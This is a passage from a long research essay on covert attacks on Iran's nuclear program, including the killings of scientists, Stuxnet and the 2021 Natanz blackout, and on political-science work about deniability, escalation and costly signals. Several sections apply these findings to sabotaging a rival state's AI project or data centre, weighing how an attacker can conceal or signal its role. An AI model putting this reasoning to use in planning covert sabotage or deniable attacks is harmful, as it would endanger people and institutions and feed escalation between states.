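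Five deaths in almost eleven years fall far short of that. At the 2003 meetings, Ali-Mohammadi himself had urged his colleagues to record their work and keep their best staff, and the group planned to preserve expertise in universities under civilian cover. The Institute for Science and International Security describes the earlier deaths as disruptive in the short term and manageable in the long term. It makes the strongest opposing case, but about the much larger killings of June 2025, writing that in such a secretive program full knowledge of the latest work probably existed "only in the heads of a few".

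Fakhrizadeh was the best candidate for an exception because, according to The Economist, he probably knew more about Iran's weapons work than anyone else. But Wellerstein's point about timing gives reason to doubt that his killing caused a large delay either. The organised weapons program had ended in 2003, and no public evidence shows that Iran had restarted it by 2020. Killing its former head may have made a future bomb slower to build, but outsiders could measure that delay only if Iran tried to build one.

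Critics usually cite the growth of Iran's uranium enrichment. Responsible Statecraft's *Iran's nuclear advances went on, even as its scientists were picked off* (2020) compares inspectors' reports from before and after the first wave of killings. Iran had produced 1,763 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and was running 3,936 centrifuges in November 2009. By May 2015 it had produced almost 16,000 kilograms and had more than 19,000 centrifuges. This growth shows that the killings did not stop enrichment, but not how much Iran would have enriched without them. It is also little evidence of their effect on weapons design, on which at least three of the men attacked in 2010 had worked. Of the four men killed in the first wave, only Ahmadi Roshan is known to have worked at Natanz.

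### Fear, recruits and security

A killing might also slow a program by frightening other scientists. The journalists Dan Raviv and Yossi Melman wrote in *Spies Against Armageddon* (2012) that some Iranian scientists left nuclear work but stayed in the country, and that Chinese, Russian and Pakistani specialists turned down well-paid jobs in Iran. Their sources were anonymous, and they gave no verifiable numbers.

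Kevin Chalker, a former CIA officer, later described an American effort to exploit the same fear. In his account to *The New Yorker*, quoted in Slashdot's *America's CIA Recruited Iran's Nuclear Scientists*, the agency proposed asking scientists to defect before resorting to killing them. A more senior official confirmed the outline of his account. SpyTalk's *An Astounding Tale of CIA Ops Against Iran* (2026) notes that Chalker was hoping to repair his reputation, which is a reason to doubt his larger claim that this work kept Iran from getting a bomb.

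Fear could also keep scientists in the nuclear programme. In an article summarised in Stanford FSI's *Hecker & Milani*, the nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker and the historian Abbas Milani point out that Iranian nuclear scientists had also faced intimidation and prison from their own government. Abbasi, at least, did not withdraw. Within months of the bomb that wounded him, he was running the Atomic Energy Organization, and in a September 2011 speech to the IAEA he accused the agency of helping to prepare the killings. Years later he said on Iranian television that he would work on a nuclear weapon if asked.

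There is even less evidence on recruitment. Krzyzaniak argues that by 2020 anyone entering the field had known of the danger for a decade, so one more death would deter few of them. Responsible Statecraft adds that two well-funded universities with military ties trained new specialists every year. Neither source gives figures for applicants or resignations. Even if every post had a willing candidate, new graduates would not quickly replace an experienced manager.

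The effort diverted to security is easier to see. Guards, background checks and travel restrictions take time from research, and Krzyzaniak expected them to cause a small delay after Fakhrizadeh's death. These precautions also make the program harder to monitor. Inspectors had long wanted to interview Fakhrizadeh about suspected weapons research, but Iran refused, saying that talking to them could get him killed. The earlier killings had given officials this argument, whether or not they believed it. As Tobey observes, inspectors need to know who does what in a nuclear program, and diplomats and attackers depend on much the same information. An attack that delays the program by a few months may therefore make it harder for the attacker to know when another is needed.

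### Nearly 100 cases since 1944

Jordan and Whitlark, political scientists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the widest comparison in *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists* (2025). They collected nearly 100 cases between 1944 and 2025 in which a state captured, threatened, injured or killed a scientist to keep an adversary from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. At least four states have done this, against nine national nuclear programs. The United States and Israel allegedly account for the most attacks, and since 1950 the most frequent targets have been scientists working for Egypt, Iraq and Iran.

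They conclude that targeting scientists may delay a program but is unlikely to destroy it, and that it could strengthen a government's wish for nuclear weapons, particularly if the public comes to see the dead as martyrs. This is a sensible reading of the history, but their article does not estimate how long any delay lasts or compare targeted programs with similar programs that nobody attacked. States probably target scientists when they are most worried about a program, so rapid progress after an attack may continue the progress that prompted the attack.

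The definition is also broad enough to include both a shooting in Tehran and the Allied capture of German scientists, which gave the captors their expertise. According to a summary of an earlier talk by the University of Notre Dame's NDISC, Whitlark had identified 48 killings and joked that this was a lot only if the strategy didn't work. Jordan's CV at Georgia Tech lists the full study as work in progress.

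The death count for Iran is uncertain. Jordan and Whitlark count ten deaths between 2007 and the start of the June 2025 war, while the Institute for Science and International Security counts six. One disputed case is Ardeshir Hosseinpour, a physicist at the Isfahan uranium plant who died in January 2007. Different reports attributed his death to gas, an explosion or radioactive poison, and Tobey says it may have been an industrial accident.

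### Bombs against Israeli diplomats

Iran could respond to these attacks with violence, or by enriching more uranium and letting in fewer inspectors. Violence, such as putting a bomb under a diplomat's car, carries the more direct risk of war. Faster enrichment kills nobody, and Iran can do it without proving who attacked or admitting how much damage the attack did. But it may be the worse response for a state that sabotaged the program to delay a nuclear weapon, because, unlike violence, it brings Iran closer to one.

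Iran's first response was violent. In 2011 its ambassador to the IAEA, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, called the killings a crime against humanity but said that Iran was "not going to retaliate". If Levitt (2013) is right in *Hizballah and the Qods Force in Iran's Shadow War with the West*, Iran was already retaliating. He dates the start of a large campaign against Israeli, American and other targets to early 2010. Its planners were Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement that Iran supports, and the Qods Force, the branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guards that operates abroad.

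On 13 February 2012 a motorcyclist in New Delhi stuck a magnetic bomb to an Israeli embassy car, wounding a diplomat's wife. Police in Tbilisi, Georgia, found and defused a similar bomb the same day. The next day in Bangkok, an Iranian threw a grenade at police, but it bounced off a tree and blew off his legs. Iran denied involvement, but the attacks looked like a direct reply to the death of Ahmadi Roshan, who was killed a month earlier by a magnetic bomb attached to his car.

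But Iran and its allies had been preparing violence well before Ahmadi Roshan's death. Weisburd (2012), in *A Brief Assessment of Hizballah and Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps*, traces a campaign of murder back to at least May 2011, when gunmen killed a Saudi diplomat in Karachi. According to a timeline from the US Congress (2013), a Hezbollah member led Thai police to a warehouse in Bangkok on 16 January 2012, five days after Ahmadi Roshan died, which is too short a time to organise the store of bomb-making material there.

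According to the Washington Institute, the think tank where Levitt works, Iran's leaders wanted the campaign to avenge the Hezbollah commander Imad Mughniyeh, who had died in a 2008 car bombing, retaliate for attacks on the nuclear program, and deter a larger strike on Iran. Attacks on Saudi diplomats fit none of these aims especially well and probably stemmed partly from the rivalry between the Iranian and Saudi governments. The killing of scientists was therefore one cause of the violence, and it may explain the choice of magnetic bombs. Ahmadi Roshan's death may have affected the timing of the attacks, but it did not start the campaign.

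The low number of Israeli deaths is poor evidence of Iranian restraint. According to a summary of Levitt's study, more than 20 attacks by Hezbollah or the Qods Force were thwarted between May 2011 and July 2012. In July 2012 a bomb on a bus in Bulgaria killed five Israeli tourists and their driver. If a few more plots had succeeded, Israel might have faced strong pressure to strike back openly. Iran had decided whom to blame for the killings of its scientists despite the sponsors' denials.

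### From the 2015 agreement to the law of December 2020

The killings stopped after January 2012, and in 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. An article on the Belfer Center's website reports that many of President Obama's aides credited American sabotage with helping to persuade Iran. Krzyzaniak calls it something of a myth that American pressure brought Iran to the table, and thinks it is closer to the truth that Iranian pressure brought the Americans there. Both the agreement and the large growth in centrifuges came after the killings, but that doesn't show that the killings caused either one. In the meantime, sanctions tightened, and in 2013 Iran elected a moderate president, Hassan Rouhani, who championed the agreement.

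Trump left the agreement in 2018, and from 2019 Iran exceeded its limits step by step. In July 2020 an explosion and fire at Natanz destroyed about three-quarters of a new plant for assembling centrifuges, according to The Intercept's *Israel May Have Destroyed Iranian Centrifuges Simply by Cutting Power* (2021). Iran called it sabotage and said it would build a replacement inside a nearby mountain. That year's cyberattacks on Israeli water systems began in April, before the explosion, though The Intercept mentions such attacks as following it.

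Iran's leaders promised revenge after Fakhrizadeh's death on 27 November 2020. Parliament took the first concrete step four days later, passing a law requiring the government to enrich uranium to 20 percent, to install 1,000 faster centrifuges within three months, and to end the additional inspections agreed in 2015 unless Iran got relief from sanctions. Krzyzaniak, writing the same day, thought Iran was highly unlikely to carry out the threat to end those inspections. Iran began enriching to 20 percent in January 2021 and ended the additional inspections in February.

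Legislators had started on the bill to increase enrichment before the killing, as part of a dispute with Rouhani over how to respond to American sanctions. Rouhani's government opposed the bill because it wanted to return to the agreement once Joe Biden took office. The killing gave the bill's supporters a martyr and made opposition to the bill look weak, when the government might otherwise have delayed or softened it. The law probably passed sooner, and in a harsher form, than it would have if Fakhrizadeh had lived.

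Perkovich (2020), in *Why Was Iran's Top Nuclear Scientist Assassinated?*, suspects that the attackers wanted to prevent a settlement between Biden and Iran more than they wanted to delay a bomb. If so, a law that made a settlement harder was not a failure for them. The prospect of talks also gave Iran a strong reason to avoid killing Israelis or Americans that winter, whether or not anyone denied the attack.

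### The blackout of April 2021 and 60 percent enrichment

Talks to revive the agreement began in Vienna in April 2021. A few days later, on 11 April, an explosion cut the main and emergency power at Natanz. Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* cites an intelligence source who told the *New York Times* that someone had smuggled in a device and detonated it remotely. American and Israeli sources said Israel was responsible. The White House denied any American involvement. Israel's government did not formally claim responsibility, but its military chief said in a speech that day that enemies could see what his forces were doing across the Middle East.

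David Albright, whose institute had analysed the Stuxnet damage, thought the centrifuges were the real target. Operators must slow a centrifuge in stages to limit its vibration. If the power fails suddenly, they cannot do this, and the rotor may scrape its casing and break apart. Abbasi, by then chairman of parliament's energy committee, called the plan "very beautiful" because it had knocked out both power supplies at once.

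News reports put the setback at nine months. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA's inspectors, told The Intercept why repairs could take so long. Replacing a transformer would take only weeks, but metal dust from broken rotors could get into the pipes and wreck other centrifuges, so Iran might have to rebuild whole cascades. Leaving the damaged machines in place and installing newer ones would be quicker. Natanz had about 6,000 old IR-1 centrifuges, the only model Iran admitted losing, and 1,500 newer IR-2m centrifuges could do the same work. Heinonen thought Iran could install them within six months if it had the parts. It had already installed about 1,000 over the previous five months, the number the December law required. The program's growth since Fakhrizadeh's death had made the next attack easier to absorb.

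Two days after the blackout, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, a level it had never reached. Power stations mostly use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, and weapons need about 90 percent. The early stages of enrichment take most of the work, so going from 60 to 90 percent takes much less work than reaching 60.

Iranian officials called the move to 60 percent enrichment a response to the sabotage, and the timing supports that. Iran also had other reasons, since higher enrichment gave it something to trade in Vienna. Zarif said openly that the attack would strengthen Iran's position there. The Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, had already said in February that Iran might go to 60 percent if it needed to. The blackout probably determined when Iran did so and made the decision easier to defend at home. It is less clear whether Iran would have done it anyway, though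 an unprovoked move in the second week of negotiations would have done it more diplomatic harm.

The sabotage did not lead to war that spring, and the talks in Vienna continued even though members of parliament demanded an end to them. Judged only on avoiding violence, the sabotage was a success. But the saboteurs had disabled old machines in the underground hall, and within the week Iran started enriching uranium to 60 percent with newer machines in another building at Natanz.

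## 2016 to 2023: research on why governments keep quiet about covert attacks

Israel never formally claimed the 2021 blackout at Natanz, and Iran did not go to war over it. Political scientists have studied whether such silence helps prevent wars or whether governments keep quiet for other reasons. Much of the debate concerns *Secret Wars* (2018), a book by Austin Carson of the University of Chicago. Carson wanted to explain why, in several twentieth-century wars, a government discovered that a rival was secretly fighting it or its allies but kept the secret instead of publicly embarrassing the rival.

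### How secrecy can keep a war limited

Carson argues that leaders who want to keep a war small face two dangers. One is that voters and politicians at home who learn that a rival has killed their soldiers may demand revenge that the leader thinks unwise. The other is that governments at war tend to assume the worst about each other and may mistake a limited move for the start of a much larger one.

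Secrecy can reduce both dangers. People cannot demand revenge for an attack they have not heard of. The rival government usually finds out, but it can see how much trouble the attacker took to hide. Shulsky (2019), in his review *Secret Wars*, explains that the rival can infer from this that the attacker wants the war to stay limited. A state that intervenes covertly has to send a smaller force, do without some of its weapons and put up with awkward supply lines, and it gets no credit for standing by an ally. A state that wanted to win by any means would not accept these handicaps. If the rival then says nothing, it gives up a propaganda victory, which suggests that it also wants to limit the war.

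In tacit collusion, rival governments keep quiet about each other's covert acts because both want to avoid escalation. They need not agree to this or even discuss it. Carson compares their position to a theatre, an image he takes from the sociologist Erving Goffman. The public sees only the stage, while the two governments also see each other backstage.

Carson thinks silence has some value even when an operation has become an open secret, because a sponsor that doesn't admit its role is at least not daring its rival to respond. In his reply to critics in *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard, 2020), he says press coverage weakens secrecy's effect on escalation but does not eliminate it.

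He tested the theory on Spain's civil war in the 1930s, the wars in Korea and Vietnam, and the Soviet campaign in Afghanistan. John Schuessler, a critic in the roundtable, reports that it correctly explained 12 of 16 interventions, including the reasoning behind them. This is good evidence for the theory's explanation of why governments hide or expose interventions, but it does not show that hiding one prevented a larger war.

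### Soviet pilots in the Korean War

Carson's strongest example is the air war over Korea, which he first described in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015). From late 1950 until the spring of 1953, Soviet airmen fought in every major air battle against the American-led United Nations force. Schuessler puts the total at 40,000 to 70,000 Soviet personnel, including anti-aircraft crews. According to Soviet records, they shot down 1,097 aircraft.

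Joseph Stalin went to great lengths to hide all this. Soviet aircraft carried Chinese or North Korean markings, and the pilots had to stay away from the sea and enemy-held territory, because a captured pilot would have been proof of Soviet involvement. *Covert Wars, To What End?* (Preble, 2019) retells how they were ordered to speak on the radio only in a set of memorised Chinese words. According to one veteran, this worked until the first real fight, when they forgot the Chinese and mostly swore in Russian.

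American intelligence knew about the Soviet involvement despite the secrecy. Memos from the winter of 1951 to 1952, quoted by Winter-Levy (2019) in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, describe a "de facto air war" with the Soviet Union involving up to 30,000 Russians. As Arbitter (2020) recounts in *Book Review*, the public learned of it only in the early 1990s, when former Soviet pilots gave interviews and researchers gained access to the Soviet archives. Declassified American documents later showed that the US government had known and had deliberately kept the secret.

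American officials worried about their own public. Early in the war John Davies of the State Department predicted that Moscow would be careful, because it knew it was playing with "the volatile fire of American democracy". Paul Nitze, who ran the department's policy planning, feared that hawks would push the United States into a wider war that it had no interest in fighting. One influential hawk was General Douglas MacArthur, the UN commander, who wanted to carry the war into China and said so publicly until President Harry Truman dismissed him in April 1951. News that Russians were killing American airmen would have helped MacArthur's supporters in Congress.

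The records are good evidence of why officials kept quiet. It is harder to say whether their silence prevented a war with the Soviet Union, since both governments had other strong reasons to avoid one. Preble also doubts that the American public would have pushed so hard for war. He notes that in 2007 the George W. Bush administration stopped hiding Iran's support for the militias killing American soldiers in Iraq, and the public did not demand war with Iran. Americans were tired of the Iraq war by then, so the episode is weak evidence of how they would have reacted in 1951. But it does suggest that leaders can overestimate the public's appetite for revenge, and leaders who do so still have a reason to keep quiet.

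While the United States kept quiet about Soviet pilots in Korea, American pilots kept shooting at them, and the country was visibly at war. Jessica Weeks, another critic in Goddard's roundtable, thinks this matters because an elected leader who seems to ignore a threat may look weak. She notes that when the democracies in Carson's cases intervened covertly, they were usually also fighting openly, which let their leaders look tough. The leader of a country at peace whose laboratory has just burned down lacks the protection Truman had, though Carson suggests that such a leader could quietly brief the most hawkish legislators on any secret response.

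### Applying the theory to Iran

Tacit collusion works only if both governments fear a larger war more than losing the dispute. It also helps if few outsiders can expose the attack, and if the victim can hide the harm or explain it away.

Iran and the United States probably met the condition about fear during the years of Stuxnet and the first killings. Neither wanted a war, and no single centrifuge hall or scientist was worth one. Israel's case is more doubtful because its leaders were openly considering air strikes at the time. Schuessler thinks this condition is more restrictive than Carson admits. In his view, the great powers in Carson's cases fought secretly because they could accept losing. He does not expect the same in a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, where both would have much more at stake.

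Outsiders had little chance of exposing the Soviet pilots, who fought above territory their own side held and whose government never admitted their presence. Stuxnet also stayed secret for about three years, until an antivirus company, independent analysts and UN inspectors revealed the malware and the likely damage. Neither Iran nor the attackers could have prevented the exposure. The killings were public from the start.

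At first, Iran did not know it had been attacked and could blame Stuxnet's damage on its unreliable centrifuges. After the malware was discovered, Iran's leaders called the damage minor. That looks like tacit collusion, but Shulsky suggests a simpler motive, which Carson underrates. A government looks weak if it complains loudly about an attack and then does little about it. Ahmadinejad's and Salehi's statements about the malware do not help to decide between the two explanations.

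The killings fit the idea of collusion less well, because Iran publicly accused Israel and the United States and promised revenge. Iran still did not start an open war over them, and silence can't be the reason. More likely, it knew that it would lose a war and had other ways to respond, from putting bombs under diplomats' cars to speeding up enrichment. Israel's refusal to claim the killings may also have helped by sparing Iran's leaders an open challenge, but the evidence does not separate this effect from that of Iran's military weakness.

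The law that Iran's parliament passed after Fakhrizadeh's death supports Carson's view of domestic pressure, because the public killing strengthened the hardliners. But the hardliners used their advantage to expand uranium enrichment, and nobody in the limited wars Carson studied had quite the same option.

### From limited wars to peacetime sabotage

Carson developed his theory for wars already under way in which outside powers run sustained covert campaigns, and he never claimed that it covered attacks like these. In the E-International Relations interview *Austin Carson* (2019), he says that secrecy in peacetime covert action or isolated raids often has other causes.

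His point about domestic pressure applies fairly well in peacetime. A government that discovers sabotage may face demands for revenge, and it has good reason to avoid them if they could lead to a new war. The victim would find the attacker's restraint harder to interpret than in wartime. In Korea, each side could see the limits the other was observing. Soviet pilots stayed away from the UN lines, and the United States did not bomb their bases in China. Countries at peace have only one obvious limit, not attacking each other, and sabotage breaks it. The victim may conclude that the attacker does not want a war for now, but it cannot know how many more attacks are coming.

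The attacker may also be hiding the operation from its own voters. Schuessler suggests that the public may be too reluctant to fight before a war and too eager once it has begun. If so, a government hides things from hawks during a war, but in peacetime its concern is voters who would object to the operation. A victim that suspects this peacetime motive has little reason to treat the secrecy as a sign of moderation.

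Carson himself also raises a problem with collusion. If the victim's silence makes covert intervention safer, states will intervene more often. A government that covers up an act of sabotage to avoid a crisis may therefore encourage further attacks.

Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, argue that cyber operations can relieve pressure in calm times but provoke escalation in a crisis. A state that waits to sabotage a rival's AI project until a decisive breakthrough seems close would probably be acting when relations were at their worst, so the sabotage could provoke escalation. Such a state would also not fit Schuessler's description of powers that can tolerate losing.

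### Other reasons for silence

Rory Cormac and Richard Aldrich, British historians of intelligence, argue in *Grey Is the New Black* (2018) that the usual idea of deniability is mistaken. In their view, denials were often implausible even in the Cold War, and modern media and the use of special forces and private contractors have made them more so. Leaders have nevertheless continued covert action and learned to use implausible deniability, in which almost everyone knows who was responsible and the sponsor benefits from not saying so. Cormac and Aldrich would therefore define covert action as interference that the sponsor does not acknowledge, whether or not it is secret.

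Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, make a similar distinction between deniability and uncertainty. Hardly anyone doubted that the soldiers without insignia who appeared in Ukraine in 2014 were Russian, but Russia could still deny sending them. Israel's killings in Iran resemble this case more than the Korean one. If a would-be saboteur's benefit depends on the victim's public not knowing about the operation, one good journalist can destroy it. Much of the benefit may survive a newspaper story if it comes instead from the operation going unacknowledged.

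In a 2018 article on media technology and covert action, Michael Joseph and Michael Poznansky used evidence from declassified American interventions to argue that covert action is less attractive where communications networks are dense, because news of an operation spreads more easily there. Winter-Levy lists newer threats to secrecy, including commercial satellite images, smartphones and private investigators. Bellingcat, a group of online researchers, apparently identified the Russian agents who poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England, and British officials reportedly learned of some of its findings shortly before the public did. Exposure was common even before these changes. Lindsey O'Rourke studied 64 covert American attempts to change foreign governments between 1947 and 1989 and, as Preble reports, found that most did not stay secret. These were coups, rigged elections and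 rebellions, which involve many more people than a piece of malware does, so her finding probably overstates the risk of exposure for the quietest kinds of sabotage.

Poznansky also offers a legal explanation for sponsors' silence in *Feigning Compliance* (2019). The UN Charter forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. He argues that states act covertly when they have no acceptable legal excuse, because they do not want to be seen breaking rules they expect others to follow. O'Rourke similarly writes that secrecy lets a state contradict its public values. A state has a further legal reason to deny an act. According to the lawyer Alexandra Perina, whose argument Winter-Levy summarises, acts that states refuse to admit cannot count as evidence of the state practice from which customary international law develops.

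Of these explanations, Poznansky's best fits the sabotage of a civilian computing project. The attacker would have no convincing claim of self-defence, so it would have a reason to hide its role even without a risk of retaliation. But his argument explains only the attacker's silence. The victim of an unlawful attack would normally want to publicise it, so its silence would need another explanation, such as fear of escalation (Carson) or fear of looking weak (Shulsky).

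### What people say they would want

Archival records, usually released decades later, show what a few officials were thinking. Researchers have tested whether covertness reduces public demand for revenge by describing imaginary attacks to groups of people and changing one detail at a time.

Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, varied the type of attack, the damage, how soon the government identified the attacker and how certain it was. Slow or uncertain attribution, which they called covertness, affected support for retaliation more than any other factor, reducing it after both physical attacks and cyberattacks. Support was high whatever the scale of the attack, and the amount of damage made no clear difference.

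Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider had found in 2019 that the public was less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. Hedgecock and Sukin's result offers a possible explanation, since cyberattacks usually take longer to discover and are harder to attribute. If that is right, the victim's doubt protects the attacker, and would protect them less if investigators quickly proved who was responsible. In a survey described in Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), support for retaliation was lower when the government was less certain who had attacked. The survey asked 2,025 people to choose between pairs of scenarios, for example one in which intelligence agencies were 70 percent sure that China had attacked and another in which they were 40 percent sure that it was Britain.

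Researchers disagree about whether greater damage makes people want harsher retaliation. According to Inkstick's *Ladder Theory Part II*, Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave found that it did for cyberattacks. Deaths mattered most, but people demanded similar retaliation for billions of dollars in economic damage as for several deaths. This suggests that wrecking expensive computers could cause considerable anger even if nobody died.

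Bloch and McManus (2024), in *Denying the Obvious*, tested whether a denial helps when the evidence contradicts it. They told Americans that foreign warships had sunk two US oil tankers in the Persian Gulf. Half read that the accused government had claimed responsibility, and half read that it had denied responsibility. The researchers combined support for condemnation, sanctions, air strikes and invasion into a scale from 0 to 100.

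| Experiment | Participants | Accused country | Evidence of its guilt | Effect of a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 954 | Iran | Independent observers said the ships looked Iranian | Support for escalation fell by nearly 14 points |
| September 2022 | 477 | Qatar | Independent observers said the ships looked Qatari | A fall about half as large again |
| July 2023 | 492 | Iran | Witnesses, satellite images, foreign intelligence and press investigations | A fall less than a quarter as large as in the first experiment, and possibly due to chance |

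In the first experiment, Iran's denial reduced support for air strikes by 22 percent and support for war by 19 percent. Bloch and McManus estimated that doubt about who was responsible explained 32 percent of the overall effect, less concern about America's reputation explained 22 percent, and feeling less insulted explained 10 percent. With Qatar, a friendlier country whose denial people found easier to believe, doubt explained 60 percent.

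The small effect in the third experiment is the most relevant to serious sabotage, because the victim could publish whatever evidence it had. An earlier experiment by Pischedda and Cheon is also discouraging for the attacker. Participants read about an explosion at a NATO base, and whether Russia admitted or denied responsibility made no significant difference to their support for an air strike or war. Implausible denials may still help, but the experimental evidence is much stronger for denials that leave some room for doubt.

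### The West Point experiment

Most participants in these surveys had no military training. For their 2026 study, Sukin and Hedgecock questioned 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, nearly all of whom would soon become officers. The cadets read about an attack on American forces in Somalia that caused four US military and eight civilian casualties. Some read that it was an armed attack, others that it was a cyberattack. The attacker was the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no known sponsor. The cadets then chose a response, from doing nothing to a physical attack on the state responsible.

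Sukin and Hedgecock conclude that deniability makes escalation more likely but less intense. The claim about likelihood depends heavily on how they define escalation. They counted a response as escalation if it crossed a line that the original attack had not crossed, for example by answering a cyberattack with physical force or punishing a state for what its insurgents had done. By this measure, 40.7 percent of cadets escalated after a cyberattack and only 5 percent after an armed attack. But if a cadet wanted to bomb the insurgents after either kind of attack, that choice would count as escalation after a cyberattack and as a reply in kind after an armed one.

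The researchers recognise that a severe attack leaves less room to escalate, and they checked that the cadets were not choosing at random. After a cyberattack by Iranian-sponsored insurgents, for instance, 54 percent of the cadets escalated, compared with the 43 percent expected from random choice. But this check does not rule out that the cadets had fixed preferences, so the finding that deniability makes escalation more likely remains doubtful.

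The evidence on intensity is better. When the Iranian army was the attacker, 27 percent of cadets wanted a physical attack on Iran. When the attackers were insurgents sponsored by Iran, only 7 percent did, though 71 percent of that group thought the insurgents had strong ties to Iran. Most of the cadets who explained their choices wanted to deter another attack without starting a larger war. One wrote that bombing Iran would have much broader consequences than punishing the insurgents.

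A state that sabotages a data centre with its own hackers would get much less of this protection, because the victim would have no insurgents to punish instead. Allowing for differences between the cadets, using insurgents reduced support for a physical attack on the sponsoring state by more than 20 percentage points, while using a cyberattack reduced it by about 8. Around a third of the cadets who read about a cyberattack wanted to respond with physical force, so an attacker can't count on the victim responding only through computers.

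### From survey answers to leaders' decisions

These experiments measure the pressure a leader might face, which is an important part of Carson's theory, but they do not show what the leader would do. A participant answers within minutes and bears no responsibility for the result, whereas a president hears from advisers and knows that the other side can retaliate.

Leaders also have better intelligence than the public, so a denial should create less doubt in their minds. Bloch and McManus expect leaders to care at least as much as the public about reputation and insult, which would preserve some of the effect. The cadets know more about military matters than most people, but they will start their careers leading platoons and would have no say in whether the United States attacked Iran.

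Wargames come closer to how governments decide, because players argue in groups for hours. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran one with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear power and faced one mild and one severe crisis in a territorial dispute with an equal rival. The researchers randomly gave teams a secret way into the computers that controlled the rival's nuclear weapons, knowledge of a weakness in their own system, both, or, in the control group, neither.

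Fear of being hacked did not make teams rush to use nuclear weapons, but some let lower-ranking commanders or automatic systems launch them, which raised the risk of an accidental war. Teams that could hack the rival behaved most dangerously. Their secret access made them overconfident and readier to put their nuclear forces on alert and plan attacks on the other side's arsenal.

The game did not test how a government responds after discovering sabotage, and a nuclear command system is far more sensitive than a commercial data centre. But in the game, the greater danger came from the side that held the secret, a possibility that the surveys miss. Researchers usually ask whether a covert attack will provoke the victim.

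Other games have produced more reassuring results. In *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, Jensen and Valeriano (2019) concluded from simulations and surveys that cyber operations gave players a way to respond without military force. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* warns against relying on this in a confrontation between the United States and China, because no two nuclear-armed equals have used cyber operations against each other in a military crisis. The public surveys have a similar limitation. Bloch and McManus surveyed only Americans, about attacks by much weaker countries, and they expect a denial to matter less when the attacker is strong enough to deter retaliation anyway. If the United States sabotaged a Chinese project, leaders in Beijing would decide how to respond, and they would be facing a powerful attacker and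 do not have to win elections.

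## 2014 to 2023: research on what a secret attack can signal

Leaders who discover sabotage have to work out what the attacker wants and how far it will go. The attacker may want them to know this. If a developer comes to expect every large training run to fail, it may give up, which would achieve far more than a few weeks of delay. To have that effect, the sabotage must be a costly signal, one that a less determined state would not send. The usual theory of costly signals assumes that the other side can see them.

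### Sinking costs and tying hands

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways leaders can make a threat believable. They can sink costs by spending money up front, for example on mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by creating a penalty they will face only if they back down, for example by making the threat in public, so that voters will punish a retreat.

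Fearon's model has two states, and only the first knows how much it cares about the matter in dispute. The first state can send a signal, and the second then decides whether to challenge it. If challenged, the first state fights or gives way. He finds that leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and those who send one fight if challenged. On average, leaders do better by tying their hands, although this brings a greater risk of war.

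A government can't tie its hands with an attack it denies, because it has promised its voters nothing and can stop without losing face. This is one of the attractions of denial. The government can still sink costs. The makers of Stuxnet could not recover what they spent on testing it, whatever Iran did. But Iran could conclude nothing from that spending while it didn't know about the attack. By the time analysts took the code apart and showed how much work had gone into it, Iran also knew what to look for.

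*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, by Kai Quek of the University of Hong Kong, adds two kinds of signal to Fearon's list: installment costs, which a state commits itself to paying over time, and reducible costs, which it pays at the start but can partly recover later by standing firm. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds could make a threat more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low. Preparing sabotage resembles a reducible cost in one way, since a state that has paid for secret access to a rival's computers gets a return by using it. But the preparations could work as a signal only if the rival knew about them.

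### What a failure tells the target

How much a developer learns from a failed project depends on how often such projects fail anyway. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that someone is sabotaging its project, and that sabotaged projects fail 60 percent of the time. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, divides the chance of a failure under sabotage by the chance of a failure from any cause. The arithmetic is easiest to follow with 1,000 imaginary projects, of which 100 are sabotaged:

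| | If ordinary projects fail 30 percent of the time | If ordinary projects fail 1 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Failures among the 100 sabotaged projects | 60 | 60 |
| Failures among the 900 ordinary projects | 270 | 9 |
| Chance that a failed project was sabotaged | 60 in 330, about 18 percent | 60 in 69, about 87 percent |

The sabotage is equally destructive in both columns, but in the first the developer will probably blame its own engineers, while in the second it will call the security service.

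*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) recounts that the Iranians blamed their broken centrifuges at Natanz on faulty parts, incompetent engineering or sabotage by someone inside the country. A magnetic bomb on a scientist's car, by contrast, has hardly any innocent explanation.

An attacker can raise suspicion by striking repeatedly. If the failures are independent, each one doubles the odds of sabotage under the numbers in the first column, so three in a row would bring the probability to about 47 percent. But engineers who suspect a flaw in their own design would expect it to cause trouble more than once, so they would learn less from the repetition.

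An attacker that wants the target to recognise its work must therefore do something that rarely happens by accident. It might strike just after an ultimatum, or leave traces that only a capable state could have left. But journalists and foreign governments can also notice the timing, and investigators can publish the traces, which makes the attack hard to deny. Even a developer that is 87 percent sure of sabotage still has to work out who did it and why.

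*Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis, 2026) models this kind of suspicion from the attacker's side. A leader can pursue a goal by public action, covert action, both or neither. Some leaders have scruples about covert action, and an audience wants to reward them and punish the rest. The audience may be voters, a legislature or foreign governments. It sees the public action and the outcome, but sees covert action only if someone exposes it. When exposure is unlikely, a success that no public action can explain makes the audience suspicious enough to punish the leader as if it had proof. The leader can avoid this by taking an ineffective public step that offers another explanation for the success.

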